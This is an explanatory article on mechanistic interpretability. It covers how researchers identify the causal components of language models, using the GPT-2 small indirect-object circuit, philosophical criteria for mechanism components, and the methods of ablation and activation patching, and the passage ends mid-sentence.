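# Identifying causal components in neural networks under redundancy and feedback

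## Circuits, components and interventions in a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. An automatic training procedure sets the numbers, called weights, that govern these operations. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but nobody specifies how the trained network completes a sentence or adds two numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a widening gap between what such models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

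Much of the work on closing that gap involves picking one behaviour of a network and looking for its components, meaning the parts that belong to the mechanism producing that behaviour. Components are hard to tell apart from parts whose activity merely correlates with the behaviour. Philosophers of neuroscience have long studied the same problem in brains, where redundant parts can take over from damaged ones and signals loop back to where they started.

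### The forward pass of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A forward pass is one run of a transformer from input to output. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes both the token and its place in the text. Each position then has its own running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back.

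A layer has two stages. If h is the stream as it enters the layer, the attention stage produces h′ = h + Attn(h). The second stage, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), produces h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), which is the input to the next layer.

The attention stage contains several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at every position up to that point. The comparison yields weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head then takes a weighted sum of a third vector, the value, from each of these positions, transforms the sum and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. Separate weight matrices determine which tokens a head draws on and what it carries over from them. An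 MLP processes each position separately. It expands the stream into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Because every part adds its output to the stream, the final stream equals the initial vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. A researcher can therefore estimate what one head added, but the answer is slightly approximate because the model rescales the stream before each reading, and the scale depends on all the contributions together. The parts also depend on one another. A head in layer 10 reads what earlier layers have written, so removing one early head changes the input of every later part that reads from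 the same position.

### Circuits and the behaviour to be explained

Researchers usually draw the forward pass as a graph, with the network's components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. Its nodes can be whole attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to some concept.

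In the settled sense used in philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. On this account, the search for a mechanism starts with the behaviour to be explained, and a part counts as a component only relative to that behaviour. An attention head may belong to the mechanism that completes names but not to the one that closes brackets, so a vague description of the behaviour leaves it unclear which parts count. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. Heads may be the right units for one purpose and features for another.

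*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that researchers should specify the target precisely enough to settle what kind of organisation an explanation has to capture. In practice, the target is a measurable relation between inputs and outputs. The researcher assembles prompts that exercise the behaviour and chooses a metric to score the model's output on them. "GPT-2 understands grammar" is too vague to be a target, because no measurement would show whether removing an attention head had damaged that understanding.

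### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the most thoroughly worked example. It studies GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A typical prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next token is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the model must identify Mary, the indirect object, rather than John, the subject. The researchers generated the prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects and varying which of the two names came first.

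The main metric was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the subject's name. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts the average was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name, and the correct name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts. Its average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to continuations that are neither name. The logit difference measures only the preference between the two names, so a head that raised both logits equally would score zero, even if it helped the model predict that some name comes next.

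A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries out this procedure and sorted the heads into seven classes.

| Class | Number of heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
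| Previous token heads | 2 | Token after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" onto the token that follows it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | Use that copy to locate the first "John" and signal the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Last token | Pick up the signal from the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Last token | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
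| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Last token | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Last token | Take over the name movers' work if an experimenter disables them |

Different kinds of evidence support these roles. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To test whether they copy what they attend to, the researchers passed the internal vectors of name tokens through each head's copying matrices. The original name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

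Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs recorded on altered sentences, so that the heads carried false information about who the subject was or where the name had first occurred. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T. P is 1 when the position information is the original and −1 when it points to the wrong name. T is 1 when the identity information is the original, −1 when it indicates the wrong name, and 0 when it indicates an unrelated one. With both reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model now favoured John nearly as strongly as it had favoured Mary. These heads evidently pass on a name's position in the sentence more than its identity.

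Other roles are less certain. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads hedge the prediction, which would limit the penalty for a confident mistake, but they did not test this. They also did not intervene on the MLPs when tracing the circuit, so it describes only the attention heads' roles while the MLPs run normally. In early trials, the model still did the task well after they disabled any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they disabled all the later ones at once.

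This study also introduced two standards for judging a proposed circuit. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with the rest of the network disabled, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Completeness is whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike when an experimenter removes the same parts from both.

GPT-2 small is tiny beside current models, so the circuit should not be taken as representative of them. Even in GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly influence the output do not attend to the two names. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and earlier findings are available for comparison. That study reports 79.7% accuracy for the model, which is not comparable with Wang and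 colleagues' 99.3% because the higher figure counts only how often the model scores the correct name above the other. The circuit is now so well known that language models can recite it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads, although it wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic, when most of the team worked at Redwood Research.

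### From observation to intervention

The easiest way to look for components is to observe the network as it runs. In probing, a common technique, a researcher trains a small separate classifier to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations at one place in the network. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but later parts of the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not use it.

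Probes have also misled researchers in practice. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that in poorly controlled experiments, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained models' representations. Probing can still suggest hypotheses for causal tests, and Barez and colleagues recommend it for that purpose.

Attention patterns can be misread in a similar way. A large attention weight shows where a head draws information from, but not what the head does with that information or whether anything downstream depends on it. In the IOI circuit, for example, name movers and negative name movers both attend to the correct name, so a map of attention weights would group them together, even though name movers raise the logit of "Mary" and negative name movers lower it.

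To find out whether the behaviour depends on a part, one has to change the part. Millière and Buckner draw on the philosopher James Woodward, for whom X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else in the system stays fixed. This test requires an ideal intervention, a change to one variable that affects the outcome only through that variable. Giving a patient a pill doesn't meet this standard, because it delivers a drug but also raises the patient's expectations, and a recovery might come from either. Drug trials use placebos for this reason.

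To measure the effect of replacing one head's output, an experimenter runs the model on a prompt and records the logit difference, then runs it again on the same prompt with that output overwritten by some other value. All the later layers recompute, and the resulting change in the logit difference is the effect of the replacement. Whether the later layers should recompute depends on the question. An S-inhibition head works mostly through the name movers, so an experimenter who held the name movers at their original values would find little effect and might wrongly dismiss the head.

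An effect of this kind shows that the behaviour depends on the part. Hu and colleagues point out that it does not show what the part does, since several roles could produce the same drop in the score. It also does not show whether the part belongs to the mechanism, since changing the prompt changes the output too, and nobody counts the prompt as a component. Philosophers call the relation between a genuine component and the phenomenon constitutive relevance. The best-known test for it is Carl Craver's mutual manipulability criterion, which requires that changing the part changes the behaviour and that changing the behaviour changes the part.

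Craver's criterion grew out of neuroscience, where interventions have long misled researchers. Hu and colleagues discuss a case in zebra finches, where suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but permanently damaging the same region causes only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing disturbs circuits downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself contributes. Interventions on neural networks may mislead too, because these networks also consist of many interacting parts that nobody designed one by one. But experimenters have more control over a network than over a brain. They can read every activation, set any of them to a chosen value, and run the same prompt again with everything else unchanged, whereas a neuroscientist records from a small sample of cells and can never return an animal to exactly the state it was in before.

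## The mutual manipulability test and its revision

Carl Craver set out mutual manipulability in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. He based it on experiments neuroscientists already run. They silence or stimulate part of an animal's nervous system and watch what the animal does, or they get the animal to do something and record from that part.

Craver later revised the test with two other philosophers of science, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021). Their main example is how the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. Two sensory neurons, ALML and ALMR, convert the touch into an electrical signal. Networks of other neurons carry the signal to motor neurons, which make the muscles contract. The test is meant to help identify which parts of the worm contribute to this reversal.

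### The 2007 criterion

Craver writes ψ (psi) for the behaviour of the whole system and φ (phi) for the activity of one part. In the worm, ψ is backing away from a touch, and φ might be the firing of ALML. The criterion has three conditions: X must be a part of the system, some change to X's activity must change the behaviour, and some change to the behaviour must change X's activity. The last two have formal versions:

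- CR1 (bottom-up): when an ideal intervention sets φ to the value φ₁, ψ takes the value f(φ₁).
- CR2 (top-down): when an ideal intervention sets ψ to the value ψ₁, φ takes the value g(ψ₁).

The functions f and g express dependence. If f gave the same ψ for every value of φ, changing the part would make no difference to the behaviour.

The two directions of the test exclude different things. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes Craver's discussion of blood flow in the brain, which changes when people perform cognitive tasks. Craver argues that preventing the increase in blood flow would not stop someone from doing the task, so blood flow fails CR1 and he counts it as a mere correlate of the mechanism. CR1 also excludes sterile effects, which the mechanism causes but which do not affect the behaviour. An attention head would be a sterile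 effect if it responded to the repeated name but wrote a vector that no later part of the network used.

Background conditions can pass CR1. For example, people whose hearts have stopped cannot complete words from their first letters, a common memory task, yet Craver does not count the heart as part of the word-completion mechanism. CR2 gives a reason to exclude the heart, since it beats in much the same way whether or not someone is completing words.

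CR2 drew the most criticism. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, objected that an intervention on a whole cannot be ideal, because it also changes the parts directly.

### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and his co-authors responded by dropping the idea of intervening on the whole. They describe the behaviour as a process that runs from a starting condition, ψin, to an end condition, ψout. In the worm, ψin is the touch and ψout is the backward movement. An experimenter who taps the worm's head intervenes on the start of the process, and a recording from ALML picks up a later stage. This interpretation of the experiments builds on Harinen's *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2018).

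The revised test is called matched interlevel experiments. A part and its activity belong to the mechanism if four conditions hold:

- CR1i (inhibit): an experimenter starts the process while preventing or reducing φ, and ψout changes or fails to occur.
- CR1e (stimulate): an experimenter stimulates φ, and ψout occurs.
- CR2* (record): an experimenter starts the process, ψout occurs, and φ occurs as well.
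- Matching: the activity in the inhibition and stimulation experiments is of the same kind as the activity recorded under CR2*, and its values fall within an overlapping range.

CR2* shows that the input drives the part, and CR1e shows that the part can drive the output. CR1i shows that the input cannot produce its normal result without the part. Craver and colleagues drop the original requirement that X be a part of the system, because they now take the system to be the collection of things involved in the process.

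Matching is needed because one word can cover different activities. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and an experimenter later makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. Both experiments "activate" the neuron, but the second does not show that the bursts make the worm turn. Activities can also differ in amount. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation of ALML can kill the cell, but no amount of brushing will kill it. Without Matching, an experimenter could combine the first two results and conclude that brushing kills cells by raising the neuron's firing rate. Craver and colleagues admit they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or when their ranges overlap enough.

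### Causal betweenness

On the 2021 account, a component is something that lies on the causal path from the input to the output, and the four conditions are evidence of this causal betweenness. ALML belongs to the reversal mechanism because the touch makes it fire and its firing helps to produce the movement.

In 1956, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach defined B as lying between A and C if P(C | B) > P(C | A) and P(C | A and B) = P(C | B). The second condition means that once we know B happened, also knowing that A happened doesn't change the probability of C. Wesley Salmon objected that some outcomes come about by an unlikely route. When a shot goes in off the referee's head, for example, the deflection lies on the path to the goal even though it presumably made a goal less likely. Craver and colleagues therefore require a continuous process in which A helps to produce B and B helps to produce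 C, though they leave open what "producing" means.

Baumgartner and Casini argue that this leaves betweenness unclear. It might mean only that a chain of causal links runs from input to output through the part. In that case the test is too demanding, since CR2* plus either CR1i or CR1e would establish the chain without Matching. Or it might mean that an actual change in the input can travel through the part and change the output. The first can hold without the second. The drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and in their example very low testosterone causes hair growth, but if the drug cannot lower testosterone far enough, it never causes hair growth by that route.

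The stricter meaning fits the text better and gives Matching a purpose. But Baumgartner and Casini show that, under this meaning, a part can pass all four conditions without carrying any influence from input to output. Their example has two possible routes, one through the tested part and one through a second part that always follows the input. The tested part's behavior depends on background conditions, which can be in one of three states.

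| Background | Does the input control the part? | Does the part affect the output? | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | No, the part is on regardless | Yes, the output needs both parts | CR1i: switching the part off stops the output |
| State 2 | No | Yes | CR1e: switching the part on produces the output |
| State 3 | Yes | No, the output depends only on the second part | CR2*: the part switches on with the input, and the output occurs |

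The part only takes the values on and off, so Matching holds too. But the input never controls the part in a state where the part affects the output. Baumgartner and Casini address this by keeping the background stable, holding the second route fixed and checking whether changing the input still changes the output.

A study of a language model could make this mistake by ablating a head on one set of sentences, patching it on another and recording it on a third. Running every test on the same prompt while holding the other heads fixed avoids the problem.

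### The four conditions applied to an attention head

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study complex AI systems with the discovery strategies of the life sciences. The four conditions carry over fairly directly. The table applies them to head 9.9, one of the three name movers in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. The prompt is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct answer is "Mary".

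| Condition | In the roundworm | On head 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| CR1i | Silence ALML, tap the head and see whether the worm still reverses | Ablate the head on IOI prompts and see whether the preference for "Mary" shrinks |
| CR1e | Stimulate ALML and see whether the worm reverses | Patch in the head's output from an IOI prompt, or add a steering vector to its output, and see whether the model now prefers "Mary" |
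| CR2* | Tap the head and record from ALML as the worm reverses | Run IOI prompts and comparison prompts, and record where the head attends and what it writes |
| Matching | Stimulate at rates and in patterns that a touch can produce | Keep the patched or steered values within the range the head shows on ordinary text |

Ablating the name movers has a smaller effect than the circuit diagram might suggest. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The size of the measured effect also depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the head's output.

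An experimenter can stimulate a worm's neuron while nothing is touching the worm, but a language model always has some input, so stimulating one of its components requires a prompt that does not itself elicit the behaviour. One such prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name repeats here, so the procedure that discards the repeated name favours neither Mary nor John. If patching in head 9.9's output from the original prompt makes the model assign a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John", the head can drive the output.

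CR1e as worded is awkward for the two negative name movers, because stimulating either one pushes the model away from "Mary". If ψout is the answer "Mary", that head fails the condition even though it affects the result. Defining ψout as the size of the logit difference avoids this, because both a fall and a rise then count as effects.

The recording condition is perhaps too easy to meet in a network, because most activations change whenever the prompt changes. Finding that head 9.9 behaves differently on IOI prompts and on a recipe would therefore mean little. A better comparison changes only what matters to the task. The S-inhibition heads guide the name movers mainly by a name's position, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also describes, so if the experimenter swaps the order of Mary and John, head 9.9's attention should move to Mary's new position.

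The experimenter must also specify which activity counts. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that part of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium carries out a more general procedure for copying one item from a list of options. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which works out what heads do from their weights, reports that the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small implement many relations besides copying names. Head 9.9 may therefore be active on prompts unrelated to indirect objects. That does not count against it under CR2*, which requires only that the activity occur when the behaviour does.

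The four conditions do not require a part to be specific to the behaviour, so a part that serves many behaviours could pass them. The first MLP in GPT-2 small could well be an example. The model cannot do the IOI task without it, and it lies causally between the prompt and the answer. Its output varies with the prompt, and patching that output from one prompt into another would probably carry over much of the information about the names. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to evaluating claims about circuits, compares parts like this to a factory's power line. Cutting the line stops production, but the line does not belong to any particular manufacturing process.

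The guide therefore adds a test from neuropsychology called double dissociation. Removing one circuit should impair performance on its own task but not on a second task, and removing the second task's circuit should do the reverse. To keep general-purpose parts out of a circuit, a researcher needs a test like this in addition to the 2021 conditions.

According to *The Neuroscience Lens*, most papers report only ablation, which covers CR1i but not the rest of the original tests. These papers cannot meet Matching either, because they have no recordings to compare their interventions with. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, similarly complain that many studies treat finding a part with a causal effect as a full mechanistic explanation.

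Wang and colleagues both replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads and recorded where those heads attend. Together, these results come close to meeting all four conditions. They took the replacement outputs from other sentences, so each one was a value that the head naturally takes. In steering, an experimenter can add a vector of any size, so the resulting activation may not be one that occurs naturally. *The Neuroscience Lens* recommends trying at least five strengths, because a vector may produce the behaviour only at strengths that also damage unrelated abilities.

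### Two ways to change a behaviour

Craver's original criterion required that changing the behaviour change the part. The 2021 version replaces this with starting the process and recording from the part. Baumgartner and Casini argue that starting the process doesn't change the behaviour, because the behaviour is a relation between inputs and outputs. Tapping the worm changes the input but not the relation. Changing the relation would require something like rewiring the worm's nervous system so that it responds differently to the same tap.

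They conclude that the revision has turned the search for components into an ordinary search for causes between an input and an output. This is a loss for Craver, who originally wanted a relation distinct from causation. It matters less to someone studying a language model, who mostly wants to know which parts the model's answer depends on and already has good tools for finding causes.

The stronger test is much easier to run on a network than on a worm. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, can remove or reverse a behaviour. For the IOI circuit, *The Neuroscience Lens* proposes training the behaviour away and then checking whether the name movers can still copy. The guide adds that researchers rarely test in this direction.

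Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, ran an experiment very close to this one on GPT-2 small. They fine-tuned the model on altered versions of the IOI sentences. One version replaced the final name with a random name that had not appeared earlier, so "Mark gave flowers to Rebecca" became "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie". Another repeated the subject's name, giving "Mark gave flowers to Mark". They then examined the heads in the original circuit.

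Repeating the subject's name reversed the behaviour. After five epochs (passes through the training data), the average logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, which corresponds to odds of more than 60,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong name. Head 9.9 also reversed, raising the subject's logit and lowering the indirect object's. The negative name movers switched to suppressing the subject.

Training on random names weakened the behaviour more gradually. After three epochs the name movers had completely lost their ability to copy the correct name. Chhabra and colleagues traced this loss to S-inhibition heads that now suppressed both names. Yet on one test prompt the model still ranked "Mary" first, with a logit of 21.70 against 21.40 for "Elizabeth", a name that did not appear in the sentence. Someone who checked only the top answer would have concluded that the behaviour was intact,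 even though the head had stopped copying the correct name. Retraining the model on the original sentences restored both the behaviour and head 9.9's copying.

Three epochs of training on normal IOI sentences also strengthened the unaltered behaviour, raising the logit difference to 11.56, and increased head 9.9's contribution. The head therefore changed along with the behaviour across several kinds of training, which is good evidence that it belongs to the mechanism. But fine-tuning can change the mechanism. Head 10.10, originally a backup, started to act as a name mover after the extra training. The results therefore describe a series of related circuits, so a component may belong to one of them without having belonged to the original.

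Fine-tuning is also an imprecise way to intervene on a behaviour, because it adjusts weights throughout the model and may directly alter the head under test. The main measurements were how strongly head 9.9 attended to each name and how much its output raised that name's logit, which both depend on the signals the head receives as well as on its own weights. The loss of copying after training on random names may therefore be due more to changed signals from the S-inhibition heads than to damage to head 9.9 itself.

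In Craver's criterion, φ refers to a part's activity, which can change even when the part's weights stay nearly the same. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found such a case after reducing a model's toxic output with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The weights of the vectors that promote toxic output had barely changed. The model had instead learned small adjustments, spread across its layers, that kept those vectors from activating, and the researchers could easily reactivate them. Someone who checked only the vectors' weights would miss the drop in activity and conclude that the behaviour had changed without the part changing.

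A later study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), examined four language models and argued that the explanation based on a few toxic neurons is incomplete. If toxicity is more widely distributed, checking only those neurons would miss much of what changed.

### What follows when a part fails

Philosophers also disagree about what a failed test shows. Write B for "changing the part changes the behaviour", T for "changing the behaviour changes the part" and R for "the part is a component". Craver's 2007 book makes two claims:

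- If B and T are both true, then R is true.
- If B and T are both false, then R is false.

When only one of B and T is true, the criterion does not determine whether R is true. Craver and colleagues say that they always intended this, and that the test was only ever a sufficient condition for being a component. But the criterion's second claim is equivalent to "if R is true, then at least one of B and T is true", which is a necessary condition. Baumgartner and Casini add that Craver needs a necessary condition because he wanted to separate components from everything else. Craver's treatment of blood flow supports their point. Blood flow changes with the task but does not affect performance, so T is true and B is false. The two claims above therefore do not determine whether blood flow is a component, yet Craver rules it out.

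The 2021 test is explicitly only a sufficient condition for being a component, so a part that fails it may still be one. This is a problem for research on circuits, because a circuit diagram also implies that the parts it leaves out are not components. Wang and colleagues included 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and the 2021 test could not justify leaving out the other 118. Some of those may deserve a second look, because *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* identified 21 name-copying heads besides the three name movers, and Wang and colleagues had listed only six of the 21 as backups.

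Craver and colleagues describe two kinds of component that their test can miss. One is a redundant part, such as one of a person's two kidneys, whose removal may have no visible effect. The other is a stable structure that the process relies on but does not change. Their example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the part of the frame that holds the spindle between the two pedal arms. Removing it makes pedalling useless, so it passes CR1i. But an experimenter cannot drive the bike by stimulating the bracket, as they can by turning the spindle. The bracket also does not change when someone pedals, so a recording would show nothing. Craver and colleagues think that every mechanism depends on structures like this. In the worm, for example, a neurotransmitter's chemical structure stays the same when a neuron fires.

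Baumgartner and Casini reply that the bracket cannot be causally between the pedalling and the movement, because pedalling does not affect it. If it counts as a component anyway, then gravity, road friction and mild weather should count too, since the bike's movement also depends on them. Requiring that a component be part of the bicycle is the obvious way to exclude them, but it brings back the whole system, which the revised account had dropped. Baumgartner and Casini's own theory, which gives a necessary and a sufficient condition, excludes the bracket and includes both kidneys.

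Many parts of a trained network resemble the bottom bracket. The weights stay fixed during a forward pass, so recording them on different prompts would show no difference, but changing them could destroy the behaviour. A head that wrote the same vector on every prompt would be similar. Patching its output from one prompt into another would do nothing, but deleting that output might still break something downstream. Whether such a head is a component or a background condition depends on how one settles the argument about the bracket.

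Besides interlevel experiments, Craver and colleagues mention evidence from correlations, the order of events, and physical structure. If two neurons have no synapse between them, for example, one cannot signal the other directly. Structural evidence is especially clear in artificial neural networks, because researchers know exactly how the parts connect. In GPT-2 small, they can tell from the wiring alone that what a final-layer head writes at an earlier position cannot affect the prediction at the last token, because no later layer remains to move the information there.

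## How ablation and activation patching work

Ablation and activation patching are the two standard interventions on a component of a neural network. Both overwrite the component's activation partway through a forward pass, run the later layers with the new value, and measure how the output changes. Ablation uses a value that carries little or no information about the prompt, while activation patching uses the value the same component had on another prompt.

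### The two procedures

To ablate an attention head, an experimenter runs each prompt twice, overwriting the head's output on the second run, and averages the change in the metric over many prompts.

Write m(x) for the metric on prompt x, and m(x; c ← v) for the metric when component c has the value v. The component's effect is

E(c) = average over x of [m(x) − m(x; c ← v)]

A positive effect means the model did worse without the component's usual output. A head that makes the correct answer less likely, such as a negative name mover, has a negative effect.

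Patching needs a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" to find where a model handles the landmark:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, overwriting one activation with the saved one, and let the later layers recompute.
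4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for each component of interest.

The choice of prompts determines which components patching can find. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate components that track the language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would locate components that select which fact to recall. Ablation removes all the information a component carries, so a change in the output doesn't show whether the model lost information about the landmark, the language or the kind of fact.

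### Choosing a replacement value

An experimenter who ablates a component has to put something in its place, and each common choice answers a slightly different question.

| Replacement | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | The component's average over the task's prompts | What happens if it writes the same typical vector every time? |
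| Resampled | Its value on another prompt, drawn at random | What happens if it carries information about the wrong prompt? |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt with one thing changed | Does the behaviour depend on this component registering that change? |
| Optimal constant | The single value that damages the model least | How well can the model do with no information from this component? |

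The last option comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which argues that a replacement can impair the model in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, and the experimenter wants to measure the effect of that deletion. It can also "spoof" later layers by inserting false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives contradictory signals that it never encountered in training. For example, if one head encodes John as the repeated name while a resampled head encodes Susan, the contradiction adds to the measured effect.

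To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant a* that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

a* = the value a that minimises the average over x of L(M(x; c ← a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the full model's prediction and L is a loss that grows as the two predictions diverge. Because a* has no closed-form solution, it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean.

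Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. None of the four replacements carries information about the current prompt, so they attribute the extra damage from the other three methods entirely to spoofing. On that reading, about two thirds of the damage measured by mean ablation for the median component does not come from losing the information that component supplied.

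Optimal ablation also ranked components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907 (1 means identical order). Zero ablation had the lowest correlation, at 0.590. Counterfactual ablation is popular because its two prompts share most of their words, which minimizes contradictions. But it requires matched prompts designed for each task, and the replacement still carries some information about the original.

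The experimenter must search for the optimal constant separately for each component and task, and the constant need not be a value the component ever takes. Ablating with this constant can also miss a head that writes the same vector on every prompt, the kind of stable structure that caused problems for the 2021 test. Of the five replacements, only zero ablation would be sure to change such a head's output.

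### Activations the model never produces on its own

Spoofing is part of a wider problem. An intervention can put the network into a state that no real prompt produces, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose that the joint activity of two neurons always stays within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Copying the first neuron's value from the state (1, 0) into the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1). Each value is normal for its neuron, but the combined state is 1.41 from the centre, so it never occurs without an intervention.

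Grant and colleagues also tested three common kinds of intervention on trained models: shifting activations along an average difference, rebuilding them from a dictionary of features, and swapping part of them between prompts. All three moved activations further from the natural ones than chance variation would explain.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the next weight matrix maps the unnatural part of an activation to zero, that part has no effect on the rest of the computation. Other departures activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. They built a tiny network that assigns its input to class A if any of three hidden units is active, and to class B otherwise. They then took two inputs from class B and added the average difference between the classes. Both inputs flipped to A, but one flipped only because the third unit switched on, and none of the four natural inputs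 activates that unit. The output looks like a confirmation, even though the network never uses that unit to assign a natural input to class A.

Averages can also be unnatural. In the same network, the midpoint of the two natural class A inputs activates no hidden unit, so the network assigns it to class B. This is a reason for caution about mean ablation, because the mean of a component's values may not behave like any of those values.

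Patching can also cause damage that appears only when the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a patched input gives the expected answer until a separate context signal exceeds 0.75, and then the network switches to a third class. Without the patch, the signal would have to reach 1 to cause the switch. An experimenter who tested only signals of 0.75 or less would miss the damage.

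Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and repeating the intervention in varied contexts. They also tried a training penalty that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones with the same meaning. On synthetic data, the penalty cut the average distance from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, although they stress that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, builds a similar check into a software library for reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. The library flags any patched activation that lies far from a sample of normal ones, then classes the patch as harmless if its effect on the score is small and as pernicious if the effect is large. A "pernicious" label is a reason to look again, but it cannot show that the effect is spurious,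 because Grant and colleagues found no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

### Noising and denoising

In a patching experiment, researchers usually call the prompt that elicits the behaviour "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". They can copy activations in either direction:

- **Noising** puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. Its effect is m(clean) − m(clean; c ← corrupted value), the amount of the behaviour that the patch destroys.
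- **Denoising** puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. Its effect is m(corrupted; c ← clean value) − m(corrupted), the amount that the patch restores.

Noising and resample ablation are the same operation. Both run the model on one prompt and replace a component's value with the one from another prompt. The second prompt is usually a random draw in resample ablation and a matched partner in noising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for measuring a component's importance. Noising and its reverse, denoising, can rank the same heads differently because a component's effect depends on the state of other components.

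To compare results across prompts and models, researchers often divide by the full gap between the two unpatched runs. For denoising, the normalised recovery score is

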